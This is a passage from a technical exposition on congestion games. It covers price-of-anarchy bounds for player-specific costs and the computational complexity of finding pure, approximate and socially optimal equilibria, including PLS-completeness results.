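A bound that does not depend on the number of players has to limit how much the players differ. Gairing and colleagues do this for costs of the form $c^i_r(x) = a_{i,r}x + b_{i,r}$, with nonnegative coefficients, through the *slope ratio*

$$\Delta = \max_{r}\,\max_{i,k}\,\frac{a_{i,r}}{a_{k,r}},$$

where $i$ and $k$ range over the players who can use resource $r$. If all slopes on a resource are zero, its ratio counts as 1. If only some are zero, $\Delta$ is infinite. In the example, the truck's slope on A is 10 and a tourist's is 0.1, so $\Delta = 100$.

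The ratio compares different players' slopes on the same resource, not one player's slopes on different resources. It ignores the constants $b_{i,r}$. For example, if a road takes a car $10 + x$ minutes and a truck $15 + x$, the slope ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 if the truck took $1{,}000 + x$.

### The upper bound for indivisible traffic

Gairing and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is at most

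$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Delta + 2 + \sqrt{\Delta(\Delta+4)}\Big]$$

when each player sends all their traffic by one route. The theorem allows different weights and covers mixed equilibria. Social cost counts each player's cost in proportion to their weight.

For a pure equilibrium, the proof can use the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the bound for weighted players with common costs. Let $S$ be an equilibrium with loads $x_r$ and $S^*$ an optimal profile with loads $y_r$. Let $A_r$ be the sum of weight times slope over the players who use $r$ in $S$, and $A^*_r$ the same sum over those who use it in $S^*$. Let $B^*$ be the part of the optimal cost that comes from the constant terms of the cost functions, so that $C(S^*) = \sum_r A^*_r y_r + B^*$.

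A player who switches to their optimal strategy raises the load on a resource there by at most their own weight, which is at most $y_r$. Multiplying each player's equilibrium condition by their weight and adding the results gives

$$C(S) \le \sum_r A^*_r(x_r + y_r) + B^* = C(S^*) + \sum_r A^*_r x_r.$$

The constants do not worsen the bound here, because a player who switches to their optimal strategy incurs the same constants as at the optimum.

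The last sum mixes the slopes of the optimal users with the loads of the equilibrium, and this is where $\Delta$ enters. The average slope of the optimal users of $r$ is $A^*_r/y_r$, and that of the equilibrium users is $A_r/x_r$. Neither average can exceed the other by more than a factor of $\Delta$, so $A^*_r x_r \le \Delta A_r y_r$. Multiplying both sides by $A^*_r x_r$ gives

$$(A^*_r x_r)^2 \le \Delta\,(A^*_r y_r)(A_r x_r).$$

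The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore bounds $\sum_r A^*_r x_r$ above by $\sqrt{\Delta\, C(S^*)\,C(S)}$. If $\rho^2 = C(S)/C(S^*)$, then $\rho^2 \le 1 + \sqrt{\Delta}\,\rho$, and solving for $\rho^2$ gives the bound.

Gairing and colleagues use a different inequality, $v(u+v) \le c\,u^2 + (1 + \tfrac{1}{4c})v^2$, and choose the best $c$ at the end. Their version shows that

$$\sum_i w_i\,C_i(S^*_i, S_{-i}) \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{4c}\Big)C(S^*) + c\,\Delta\,C(S)$$

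for every profile $S$, where $w_i$ is player $i$'s weight. This is a smoothness condition of the kind that Roughgarden introduced, so the bound also applies to players whose regret tends to zero.

The bound is 2.618 at $\Delta = 1$, 5.83 at $\Delta = 4$ and 101.99 at $\Delta = 100$. For large $\Delta$ it is just under $\Delta + 2$. At $\Delta = 1$ it equals the exact price of anarchy for weighted players with common costs, so player-specific constants do not make the worst case worse.

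### Equal weights

When $\Delta = 1$ and weights are equal, the usual proof of the 5/2 bound still works with player-specific constants. All users of a resource then have the same slope $a_r$, and the integer inequality from that proof gives

$$C(S) \le \sum_r a_r\,y_r(x_r+1) + B^* \le \tfrac{5}{3}C(S^*) + \tfrac{1}{3}C(S).$$

The constants again appear only in $B^*$, which is already part of the optimal cost. The bound is tight because the three-player game that reaches 5/2 with common costs also belongs to this class.

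Whole-number loads improve the bound less when $\Delta$ is larger. At $\Delta = 4$, the suitable inequality is $y(x+1) \le \tfrac{29}{9}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}x^2$. For $y = 1$ it reduces to $(x-4)(x-5) \ge 0$, which holds for all integers $x$. The slope ratio multiplies the last term by 4, so $C(S) \le \tfrac{29}{9}C(S^*) + \tfrac{4}{9}C(S)$ and the ratio is at most 5.8, compared with 5.83 for arbitrary weights.

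### Games that come close to the bound

Gairing and colleagues also proved that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and large enough $\Delta$, the price of anarchy can be at least $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ in games with equal weights, parallel links and costs proportional to load. Tiemann gives the construction, which arranges the links in layers. Players in group $i$ can use only layers $i$ and $i+1$, and each group's cost slope is $\Delta$ times that of the next group. For $\Delta = 3$, the layers have 1, 2, 4 and 4 links.

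| Group | Players | Slope | Position at equilibrium | Cost each | Position at optimum | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | all on the link in layer 1 | 9 | alone, in layers 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | two per link in layer 2 | 2 | alone, in layer 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/3 | alone, in layer 3 | 1/3 | alone, in layer 4 | 1/3 |

At the equilibrium, a player in group 1 who moved to layer 2 would be the third user of a link there and would still have a cost of 9. Group 2 keeps group 1 out of layer 2, although group 2's cost from the same congestion is only a third of group 1's, and group 3 does the same to group 2. The social cost is 36.3 at the equilibrium and 14.3 at the optimum, a ratio of 2.5.

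For $\Delta = 100$ the same construction has a ratio of about 93, but it needs more than $10^{157}$ players. The price of anarchy therefore grows in proportion to $\Delta$. For equal weights, these two bounds place it between about $\Delta$ and $\Delta + 2$ when $\Delta$ is large, but they do not determine its exact value.

If players can have different weights, a chain with one player per layer shows that the upper bound is exact. Let $t$ be the positive solution of $t^2 = \Delta(1+t)$. Player $j$ has weight $t^{j-1}$ and can use link $j$, with slope $t^{2-2j}$, or link $j+1$, with slope $\Delta t^{-2j}$. On link $j+1$, player $j$'s slope is $\Delta$ times that of player $j+1$. Suppose every player $j$ is on link $j$, at a cost of $t^{1-j}$. Moving to link $j+1$ would cost player $j$

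$$\Delta t^{-2j}(t^{j} + t^{j-1}) = \Delta(1+t)\,t^{-j-1} = t^{1-j},$$

which is no improvement. Each player contributes weight times cost, or 1, to the social cost. If every player moved up one link at the same time, each would be alone there and contribute only $\Delta/t^2 = 1/(1+t)$. The last player can have a private link with the same slope as link $N$, so that moving there saves nothing. With $N$ players, the ratio is then

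$$\frac{N}{(N-1)/(1+t) + 1},$$

which approaches $1 + t$ as $N$ grows. This is exactly the upper bound of Gairing and colleagues.

### Two players with different weights

Gairing and colleagues proved that if players can have different weights, the price of anarchy is unbounded even for two players on parallel links with costs proportional to load. Tiemann gives a family of such games with three links. In one of them, after rescaling, player 1 has weight 1 and player 2 has weight 20. At load $x$, player 1's cost is $20x$ on link 1 and $x$ on link 2, while player 2's cost is $x/8000$ on link 2 or link 3.

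Suppose player 1 is on link 1 and player 2 is on link 2. Player 1's cost is 20 and would be 21 if it joined player 2. Player 2's cost would be the same on link 3, so it has no reason to leave. The weighted social cost is $20 + 0.05 = 20.05$. If player 1 used link 2 and player 2 used link 3, the social cost would be $1 + 0.05 = 1.05$, so the ratio is about 19. A larger weight for player 2, with a suitably smaller slope, makes this ratio arbitrarily large. The slope ratio, already 8,000 in this game, rises too, so the example does not conflict with the upper bound.

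With two players of equal weight, the earlier limit of $n$ applies and the ratio cannot exceed 2.

### Traffic that divides into negligible units

In the fluid model of traffic, each player represents a class of users, and each user has a negligible amount of traffic. Gairing and colleagues compare this player to a service provider with many small clients, who are all satisfied only if none of them has a lower-cost route. If costs strictly increase with load, an equilibrium exists even when costs are player-specific.

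The price of anarchy for affine costs is then at most $4/(4-\Delta)$ if $\Delta \le 2$, and at most $\Delta$ otherwise. As with common costs, the switching user's own load drops out of the argument, and with it the term $y_r$:

$$C(S) \le \sum_r A^*_r x_r + B^* \le \sqrt{\Delta\,P^*\,C(S)} + B^*,$$

where $P^* = C(S^*) - B^*$ is the part of the optimal cost that depends on load. If there are no constants, $P^* = C(S^*)$ and the ratio is at most $\Delta$. If there are, the square root is at most $P^* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\,C(S)$, since a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. Hence $C(S) \le C(S^*) + \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\,C(S)$, which gives $4/(4-\Delta)$. Once $\Delta$ reaches 2, constants can no longer push the ratio above $\Delta$.

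At $\Delta = 1$ the upper bound is 4/3, the exact value for common costs. For large $\Delta$, Gairing and colleagues had a lower bound of only $\sqrt{\Delta}/4$, from games with two parallel links. This lower bound is trivial unless $\Delta$ exceeds 16, because the price of anarchy is always at least 1. At $\Delta = 100$ it is 2.5, compared with an upper bound of 100. They left this gap open in 2006, and Tiemann called the exact value an open problem in June 2007.

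A chain of traffic classes closes the gap. Each class can use its own link or the next one, and its costs are proportional to load. The table shows the first three classes for $\Delta = 4$.

| Class | Traffic | Cost on own link | Cost on next link | Cost per unit at equilibrium | Cost per unit after moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | x/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | x/16 | x/64 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
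| 3 | 16 | x/256 | x/1024 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

At the equilibrium, each class uses its own link. Its users would have the same cost on the next link, which carries four times as much traffic but has a quarter of the slope for them. Each class has a total cost of 1, so $N$ classes cost $N$. If all classes except the last move up one link, the last two share a link and do not benefit, but the cost of every other class falls to 1/4 because it has the same traffic at a quarter of the slope.

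For general $\Delta$, class $j$ has traffic $\Delta^{j-1}$, slope $\Delta^{2-2j}$ on its own link and slope $\Delta^{1-2j}$ on the next. Moving the classes up one link lowers the social cost from $N$ to $N/\Delta + 2$, so the ratio approaches $\Delta$ as the number of classes $N$ grows. At $\Delta = 100$, the ratio is at least 4.8 with 10 classes and 83 with 1,000.

The upper bound is also exact for $\Delta$ between 1 and 2. Give each class a private road with a fixed cost equal to its cost per unit at equilibrium. Each class except the last then sends a share $\Delta/2$ of its traffic to the next link and the rest to the private road, and the last class uses only its private road. The next link carries half its equilibrium load and costs half as much per unit. A class that splits its traffic therefore has a total cost of

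$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + 1 - \frac{\Delta}{2} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{4},$$

and the ratio approaches $4/(4-\Delta)$.

Gairing and colleagues proved that on parallel links with strictly increasing costs, all equilibria of divisible traffic have the same loads and the same social cost, so choosing a different equilibrium would not lower the social cost in the chain with proportional costs. On other networks the social cost can differ between equilibria, which cannot happen with common costs. Tiemann gives a network with four classes and costs proportional to load in which one equilibrium has a social cost of 625 and another 612.5.

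*The Price of Anarchy and Computation of Equilibria* (Kliemann, 2008) extends the model by separating how much a user adds to a resource's load from how strongly the resource's delay affects that user. The motivation is sending data to many receivers at once, where a link near the source carries each item only once but its delay affects every receiver downstream. For polynomial costs of degree at most $p$, Kliemann proves an upper bound of $\gamma^{p+1}$ on the price of anarchy for large values of a parameter $\gamma$ of the game. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\gamma$, and Kliemann's experiments suggest that the lower bound is tight.

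Kapoor and Shin (2014), in *Price of Anarchy in Networks with Heterogeneous Latency Functions*, let delay depend on the amount of each type of traffic separately, so that ten trucks can slow a road more than ten cars do. If all types on a road have the same affine delay, and all positive coefficients are scaled to be at least 1, the price of anarchy is at most twice the largest coefficient, and this bound is asymptotically tight. In both models, as with $\Delta$, the possible loss grows with the differences between users.

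### Companies that split their own traffic

A freight company can divide its shipments among several routes, but unlike a class of independent users, it takes into account how its shipments delay one another. Pradeau, Meunier and Gupta (2014), in *Bounding the price of anarchy for games with player-specific cost functions*, studied this case and knew of no earlier work on the price of anarchy with player-specific costs except that of Gairing and colleagues. For $K$ companies with affine costs and $\Delta < 3$, they proved an upper bound of

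$$\frac{3\Delta(K-1)+4}{\Delta(3-\Delta)(K-1)+4}.$$

With two companies, this is 7/6 at $\Delta = 1$ and 5/3 at $\Delta = 2$. With many companies, it approaches $3/(3-\Delta)$.

If $\Delta$ can take any value, the ratio can be arbitrarily large even with two companies and two roads. For example, suppose company 1 has 100 units to send and company 2 has 1. At load $x$, company 1's cost per unit is $x$ on road a and $x + 200$ on road b, while company 2's is $20{,}000x + 1$ on a and $1{,}000{,}000x$ on b. At the only equilibrium, company 1 uses a and company 2 uses b, and the total cost is 1,010,000. If they exchanged roads, the total would be 50,001, about a twentieth as much, but company 1's cost would triple, so it stays on a.

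Pradeau and colleagues obtained arbitrarily high ratios by making one company's demand much larger than the other's, but left open whether this is necessary. The chain of traffic classes shows that it is not. If $\Delta$ is a whole number, one can split every class into companies that all have the same small demand. As that demand shrinks, each company's effect on its own costs vanishes, and the equilibria approach the one for divisible traffic, where the ratio can be close to $\Delta$.

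### Adding up costs that players value differently

Social cost adds the players' costs, so it assumes that they share a unit. When costs are player-specific, rescaling one player's costs leaves the pure equilibria the same but can change the social cost, the optimum and $\Delta$.

The costs in the example with the truck and the tourists were in dollars. If they are measured in minutes instead, everyone has the same slope on road A, so $\Delta = 1$. The equilibrium then takes $9 \cdot 9 + 9.9 = 90.9$ minutes in total. The lowest possible total is 74.9 minutes, with five tourists on A, four on the scenic road and the truck on the freight road. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.2 in minutes but 5.6 in dollars, although the drivers behave the same way. The best assignment in dollars, which leaves A to the truck, takes 91 minutes in total, slightly longer than the equilibrium.

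The price of anarchy in the chain of traffic classes depends even more on the unit of cost. If we multiply the costs of class $j$ by $\Delta^j$, both classes that can use a link have the same slope on it. The costs are still proportional to load, so the slope ratio is 1 and the equilibrium is optimal in the new units. The price of anarchy is high in the original units because they give more weight to the delays of some classes, and those classes lose a great deal by that measure.

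In some games, no choice of units removes every difference between the players' costs. In the earlier game with resources $e$, $f$, $p$ and $g$, the players' slopes differ by a factor of 2 in opposite directions on $e$ and $f$. Rescaling one player's costs to bring the slopes closer on $e$ moves them apart by the same factor on $f$, so making them equal on $e$ would make them differ by a factor of 4 on $f$. Therefore $\Delta$ is at least 2 in any units.

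A sum of costs can also be hard to interpret when players' costs differ because their beliefs differ. In Tiemann's case of uncertain link capacities, all players on a link experience the same delay, whatever they expected. The social cost is the sum of the delays that players expect, which can differ from the total delay they experience.

*How Good is Bargained Routing?* (2016) evaluates the whole network by one user's cost function at a time instead of adding different users' costs. For each user, it divides their cost per unit of traffic at the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost per unit that a planner could achieve if everyone had that user's cost function. The *price of heterogeneity* is the largest of these ratios. Since each ratio involves only one user's cost function, changing the units of that user's costs does not affect it.

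## The difficulty of computing a pure equilibrium

When all players share the same cost functions, improvement steps always end at a pure equilibrium, but reaching it can take exponentially many. No known method is fast for every congestion game. Such a method would be hard to find, because Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that it would also quickly solve every problem in PLS, a large class of searches for a local optimum.

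Improvement steps reach a pure equilibrium quickly when costs are small whole numbers. Each step lowers Rosenthal's potential by at least 1, so the number of steps is at most the potential's starting value. But a game's description gives its costs in digits, and each extra digit allows a cost ten times as high. With 30-digit costs, the bound exceeds $10^{29}$ steps, even if the description fits on a page. The bound is therefore exponential in the length of the description.

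### The class PLS

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete when costs are player-specific. When costs are common, one always exists and the only difficulty is finding it, so researchers compare the problem with other search problems that always have a solution.

PLS stands for "polynomial local search". As Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, define it, a problem belongs to PLS if polynomial-time algorithms can

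- recognize a solution and produce one to start from;
- compute the value of any solution;
- list the solution's neighbors, which are the solutions one small change away.

The task is to find a solution at least as good as all its neighbors. It need not be the best overall or the one that a step-by-step search would reach.

Finding a pure equilibrium fits this definition. The solutions are the profiles, the value to minimize is Rosenthal's potential, and the neighbors of a profile are the profiles reached when one player switches strategy. In a network game, a driver can have too many routes to list, but it is enough to list one neighbor per driver, the profile that results from that driver's best response.

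A *reduction* from problem A to problem B translates, in polynomial time, every instance of A into an instance of B and every solution of that instance of B back into a solution of the original instance. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is *PLS-complete* if it belongs to PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it.

David Johnson, Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class in 1988 and gave its first complete problem, FLIP. An instance of FLIP is a logical circuit that turns a string of bits into a number, and the task is to find a string whose number doesn't increase when any single bit is changed. Since a circuit can carry out any polynomial-time calculation, FLIP can simulate any local search.

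### Players who choose sides of a cut

A *cut* divides the vertices of a graph into two sides. In a graph with weighted edges, the weight of a cut is the total weight of the edges between the two sides. A cut is locally maximal if moving any single vertex to the other side does not increase the cut's weight. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a locally maximal cut is PLS-complete.

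This problem reduces to finding a pure equilibrium. Each vertex becomes a player who chooses left or right. Each edge $e$ with weight $w_e$ becomes a left resource and a right resource, each of which costs $w_e x$ at load $x$. Each player uses the resources on their chosen side for every edge at their vertex.

The edge between two neighbors costs each of them $w_e$ if they are on opposite sides. If they are on the same side, they share a resource, and the edge costs each of them $2w_e$. A player's cost is therefore the total weight of their edges, which is fixed, plus the weight of their edges to neighbors on their own side. Switching sides lowers the player's cost by the amount it adds to the weight of the cut, so the pure equilibria of the game are the locally maximal cuts of the graph.

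In an example with three players, the edge between players 1 and 2 has weight 3, the edge between players 1 and 3 has weight 2, and the edge between players 2 and 3 has weight 1. All three players start on the left.

| Left | Right | Weight of cut | Potential | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 0 | 18 | player 3 moves right, cost falls from 6 to 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 15 | player 1 moves right, cost falls from 8 to 7 |
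| 2 | 1, 3 | 4 | 14 | player 3 moves left, cost falls from 5 to 4 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 13 | none, since this is an equilibrium |

Player 3 moves to the right and later returns. In larger graphs with weights of very different sizes, players can go back and forth exponentially many times. Some weighted graphs have a starting cut from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. Each move of a vertex is a switch by a player, so the corresponding games have profiles from which the players need exponentially many improvement steps in any order.

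Fabrikant and colleagues used a similar reduction that replaces edges with groups of three players, who incur a cost only if all three make the same choice. They also proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in network games where drivers have different origins and destinations. In 2008, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking gave a reduction that produces network games with linear costs.

Predicting which equilibrium the players will reach can be harder still. Scheder and Tantow note that, for reductions that preserve the steps of the search, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a standard step-by-step search ends at a given solution. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes all of NP. An algorithm for computing a pure equilibrium does not have to solve this problem, because it can return any equilibrium.

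A game can be quick to solve by other means even when improvement steps are slow. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) studies problems in which each variable interacts with at most two others, so that the variables form paths and cycles. From some starting points, every local search takes exponentially many steps. In the corresponding congestion games, each player shares resources with at most two neighbors. One can minimize the potential of such a game quickly by working along each path and recording, for each choice of the current player, the lowest potential achievable so far.

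### What is known about the difficulty of PLS

No polynomial-time algorithm for a PLS-complete problem is known, and nobody has proved that none exists. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If P equaled NP, a solution that can be checked in polynomial time could also be found in polynomial time, and a pure equilibrium can be checked that quickly. Whether P equals NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

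The usual evidence of difficulty, a proof that the problem is NP-hard, is probably unavailable too. Suppose one could translate every logical formula into a congestion game so that any pure equilibrium revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. An equilibrium of the game would then be a short proof that an unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. Every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof, as every "yes" answer does, so NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

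Cryptography provides some evidence that PLS is hard. In the random oracle model, all algorithms can look up values of the same random function. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) credits Bitansky and Gerichter with proving in 2020 that PLS is hard on average in this model, meaning one can quickly generate instances that no polynomial-time algorithm solves reliably. Without a random oracle, some assumptions behind public-key encryption also imply that PLS is hard on average. Nobody knows whether the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, is enough to imply it.

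The many computer-generated proofs of autumn 2026 did not change this situation. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them about the difficulty of PLS. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Neither PLS-completeness nor the NP-hardness results below depend on that hypothesis. The new algorithms are also far from polynomial. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time for $n$ variables as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$.

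Allowing players to randomize leads to a different problem, which is complete for a smaller class called CLS.

### Matroid games

If each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, best responses reach an equilibrium quickly, however large the costs are. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved this using only the order of the costs. They list the costs of all $m$ resources at all loads from 1 to $n$ and rank them from lowest to highest, giving equal costs the same rank, so no rank is above $nm$. They then compute Rosenthal's function with these ranks in place of the costs.

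Suppose a player makes a best response that replaces base $B$ with base $B'$. One can pair the resources the player gives up with those the player joins so that reversing any one swap in $B'$ still leaves a base. Since $B'$ has the lowest possible cost, reversing a swap cannot lower the player's cost, so each new resource costs no more than the one it replaces and has no higher rank. At least one costs strictly less, because the player's total cost has fallen, so the sum of ranks falls by at least 1.

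If each player uses at most $k$ resources, the sum has at most $nk$ terms, each at most $nm$, so the players reach an equilibrium within $n^2mk$ best responses. Suppose 30 firms each connect the same ten offices, using nine of 45 possible cables. The game has $10^{240}$ profiles, but the firms need at most 364,500 best responses.

In other games, a player might swap three resources that cost 4 each for one that costs 10. The player saves 2, but the sum of ranks can rise because the new resource's rank may exceed the other three combined. *Congestion Games with Complementarities* (Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik, 2018) reports that Ackermann and colleagues also proved that the matroid property is necessary to guarantee that players reach an equilibrium in polynomial time when costs never fall with load.

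With player-specific costs, the ranks differ between players and best responses can cycle. But in a matroid game, adding players or resources one at a time still finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Networks with a common origin

Fabrikant and colleagues also found a fast algorithm for network games in which all drivers have the same origin and destination and costs never fall with load. It minimizes the potential without simulating the drivers' moves.

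Replace each road with $n$ parallel copies that admit one driver each and have fixed prices $c_r(1), c_r(2), \dots, c_r(n)$. Then find the lowest-priced way to send $n$ drivers from the origin to the destination. If $x$ drivers use a road, the lowest-priced plan puts them on its $x$ cheapest copies, at a total price of

$$c_r(1) + c_r(2) + \dots + c_r(x),$$

which is the road's contribution to Rosenthal's potential. Minimizing the total price therefore minimizes the potential. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time with a whole number of drivers on every road.

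For example, let three drivers choose between road A, which costs $x$ at load $x$, and road B, which costs $2x$. The copies of A have prices 1, 2 and 3, and those of B have prices 2, 4 and 6. The three cheapest copies have prices 1, 2 and 2, so two drivers take A and one takes B. Each driver then has a cost of 2, and none can do better by switching.

Ackermann and colleagues extended the method to drivers who share an origin but have different destinations. They add a final point and connect each destination to it by zero-cost roads, one for each driver who must end there. If drivers also have different origins, the method fails, because the minimum-cost flow may connect one driver's origin to another driver's destination.

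Giving all players the same strategies makes a pure equilibrium easy to find only if the strategies have a suitable structure. In general, finding one in a symmetric game is as hard as in any congestion game, because every congestion game can be made symmetric. The symmetric game has a role for each original player, and each role has an added resource that costs nothing for one user and a prohibitive amount for two or more. Every player can choose any role, together with one of its strategies. If two players chose the same role, some other role would be vacant and either of them would gain by taking it. At a pure equilibrium each role therefore has one player, and the strategies form an equilibrium of the original game.

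The fast algorithms also work for a stricter kind of equilibrium. An equilibrium is *perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in which players choose every strategy by mistake with a small probability, as that probability goes to zero. This excludes some equilibria that depend on other players never making a mistake. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a pure perfect equilibrium in polynomial time in symmetric network games and symmetric matroid games. It also gives examples of other potential games in which best responses reach an ordinary equilibrium quickly but take exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, and of games in which the opposite is true.

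### Approximate equilibria

Drivers may not bother to change their route to save a few seconds. For $\alpha \ge 1$, an *α-equilibrium* is a profile in which no player can lower their cost by more than a factor of $\alpha$, so at a 2-equilibrium no player can cut their cost by more than half.

Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2008 that finding an α-equilibrium is PLS-complete for every computable $\alpha > 1$ if the cost functions can be steep enough. Even an α-equilibrium in which players might still reduce their costs by 99% can therefore be hard to find.

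Cut games with edge weights that grow so fast that every improvement is large do not prove this, because the best cut is easy to find when each edge outweighs all lighter edges combined. One considers the edges from heaviest to lightest and puts each in the cut unless earlier choices prevent it.

Scheder and Tantow found a problem that remains hard when the weights grow this fast, and used it to give a much shorter proof of Skopalik and Vöcking's theorem. An instance is a list of logical clauses in order of importance, each with at most four variables or their negations. Changing one variable is an improvement if the most important clause it affects becomes true. Finding an assignment that no such change improves is PLS-complete.

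To turn the list into a game, each variable becomes a player who chooses true or false, and each clause becomes a resource. A player uses a clause if it contains their variable and their choice does not make the clause true. Clause number $j$ is false exactly when the players of all its variables use it. It then costs each of them $(1+\alpha)^j$, and otherwise it costs nothing.

Suppose that changing a variable makes clause $j$ true and affects no more important clause. Before the change, the player's cost is at least $(1+\alpha)^j$. Afterwards, at worst all the less important clauses are false, so the cost is at most

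$$1 + (1+\alpha) + \dots + (1+\alpha)^{j-1} = \frac{(1+\alpha)^j - 1}{\alpha}.$$

The player's cost therefore falls by more than a factor of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the clauses have costs 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and a player who avoids the cost of 27 has a cost of at most 13 afterwards. No player in an $\alpha$-equilibrium can reduce their cost by more than a factor of $\alpha$, so every $\alpha$-equilibrium gives a solution to the original problem. Every player in this game has just two strategies and every resource has at most four users.

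The proof also works with polynomial costs, but the degree must increase with the number of clauses. With 100 clauses and $\alpha = 2$, the construction uses a degree of about 550. The proof therefore does not apply to linear or quadratic costs.

In 2011, Caragiannis, Fanelli, Gravin and Skopalik gave an algorithm that finds a $(2+\varepsilon)$-equilibrium of a game with linear costs in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. Feldotto and colleagues give the algorithm's approximation factor as $g^{O(g)}$ for polynomial costs of degree at most $g$ with nonnegative coefficients, which is a constant for any fixed degree. In *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020), Vijayalakshmi and Skopalik lowered the factor for linear costs to about 1.61.

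Letting players move whenever they can lower their cost by a factor of $\alpha$ is not enough. Such a move lowers the potential substantially if the player's cost is high, but barely lowers it if that cost is a tiny fraction of the total. The 2011 algorithm therefore settles players with high costs first, so that later moves by players with low costs hardly affect them.

In symmetric games, a player with a high cost can copy one with a low cost, so large differences in cost are less of a problem. Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair proved that players in these games quickly reach an approximate equilibrium if the cost functions satisfy a mild condition.

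### Finding the cheapest equilibrium

An equilibrium with a low social cost may be hard to find even when some equilibrium is easy to find. Suppose two drivers with different origins and destinations travel on a map of $m$ one-way roads. A road costs a driver 0 if only that driver uses it and 1 if both do. The potential is the number of shared roads, so the drivers reach an equilibrium within $m$ improvement steps.

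The lowest social cost of any equilibrium is zero exactly when the drivers can all take routes that share no road. Deciding whether such routes exist is the NP-complete problem that Ackermann and Skopalik used for player-specific games. An algorithm that always finds an equilibrium whose social cost is within some finite factor of the minimum must find one with zero cost whenever one exists, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP.

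The cut game shows that finding an equilibrium with the lowest social cost is also hard with linear costs. If every edge has weight 1, the players reach an equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are edges. The social cost is 2 for each edge in the cut and 4 for every other edge, so the profiles with the lowest social cost are the maximum cuts. These are also locally maximal and therefore equilibria, so finding an equilibrium with the lowest social cost means finding a maximum cut, which is NP-hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a cut with more than about 88% of the maximum number of edges.

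The problem is easier for games on parallel links. Meyers and Schulz (2008) report in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games* that Ieong and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for the best equilibrium of these games, whatever the common cost functions.

### Finding the lowest social cost

A planner who can assign routes can try to minimize social cost directly, without needing an equilibrium. Meyers and Schulz determined how hard this is in network games with common costs. In the table, "no finite factor" means that it is NP-hard to decide whether the lowest social cost is zero, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor unless P = NP.

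| Cost per user as load rises | Same origin and destination | Same origin only | Different origins and destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls, and total cost is convex | polynomial | polynomial | no finite factor |
| Never falls | NP-hard | NP-hard | no finite factor |
| Never rises, and total cost is concave | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Never rises | polynomial | no finite factor | no finite factor |
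| Can rise and fall | no finite factor | no finite factor | no finite factor |

A road's total cost, $x\,c_r(x)$, is convex if each new user adds at least as much to it as the previous one did. If this holds for every road, the method for minimizing the potential also minimizes the social cost when the cost of the $k$th copy of a road is the amount that the $k$th driver adds to that road's total cost.

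This method fails without convexity. Suppose a road costs a lone driver nothing but costs each driver 1 when two or more use it. The second driver adds 2 to the total cost but the third adds only 1, so it is better to concentrate traffic on roads that are already shared. Meyers and Schulz use this to encode the problem of dividing $3q$ numbers into $q$ groups of three with equal sums. Each number becomes a junction through which that many extra drivers pass, and each group becomes a destination that must receive a fixed number of drivers. Dividing one junction's extra drivers between two destinations adds 1 to the cost. If any routing avoids such divisions, the cheapest one does, and it solves the original problem. The proof also covers drivers who all have the same origin and destination, where an equilibrium is easy to find but finding the social optimum is NP-hard.

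If costs never rise with load and all drivers have the same endpoints, the planner can send everyone along the route that is cheapest when all $n$ drivers use it. No driver could have a lower cost in any other profile, so this is both the optimum and an equilibrium. When drivers share only the origin and split the cost of each link, the planner must find the cheapest set of links that connects the origin to all the destinations. This is the Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard.

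Player-specific costs make the social optimum hard to find even when each player uses only one resource. Meyers and Schulz cite a proof by Chakrabarty and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the lowest social cost of these games within any finite factor. But Milchtaich's method quickly finds an equilibrium if no player's cost falls as load increases. The hardness result depends on measuring costs rather than payoffs. Blumrosen and Dobzinski found an algorithm that comes within a factor of 18 of the maximum sum of players' payoffs, and within about 1.58 if congestion never benefits anyone.

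### Minimizing the potential

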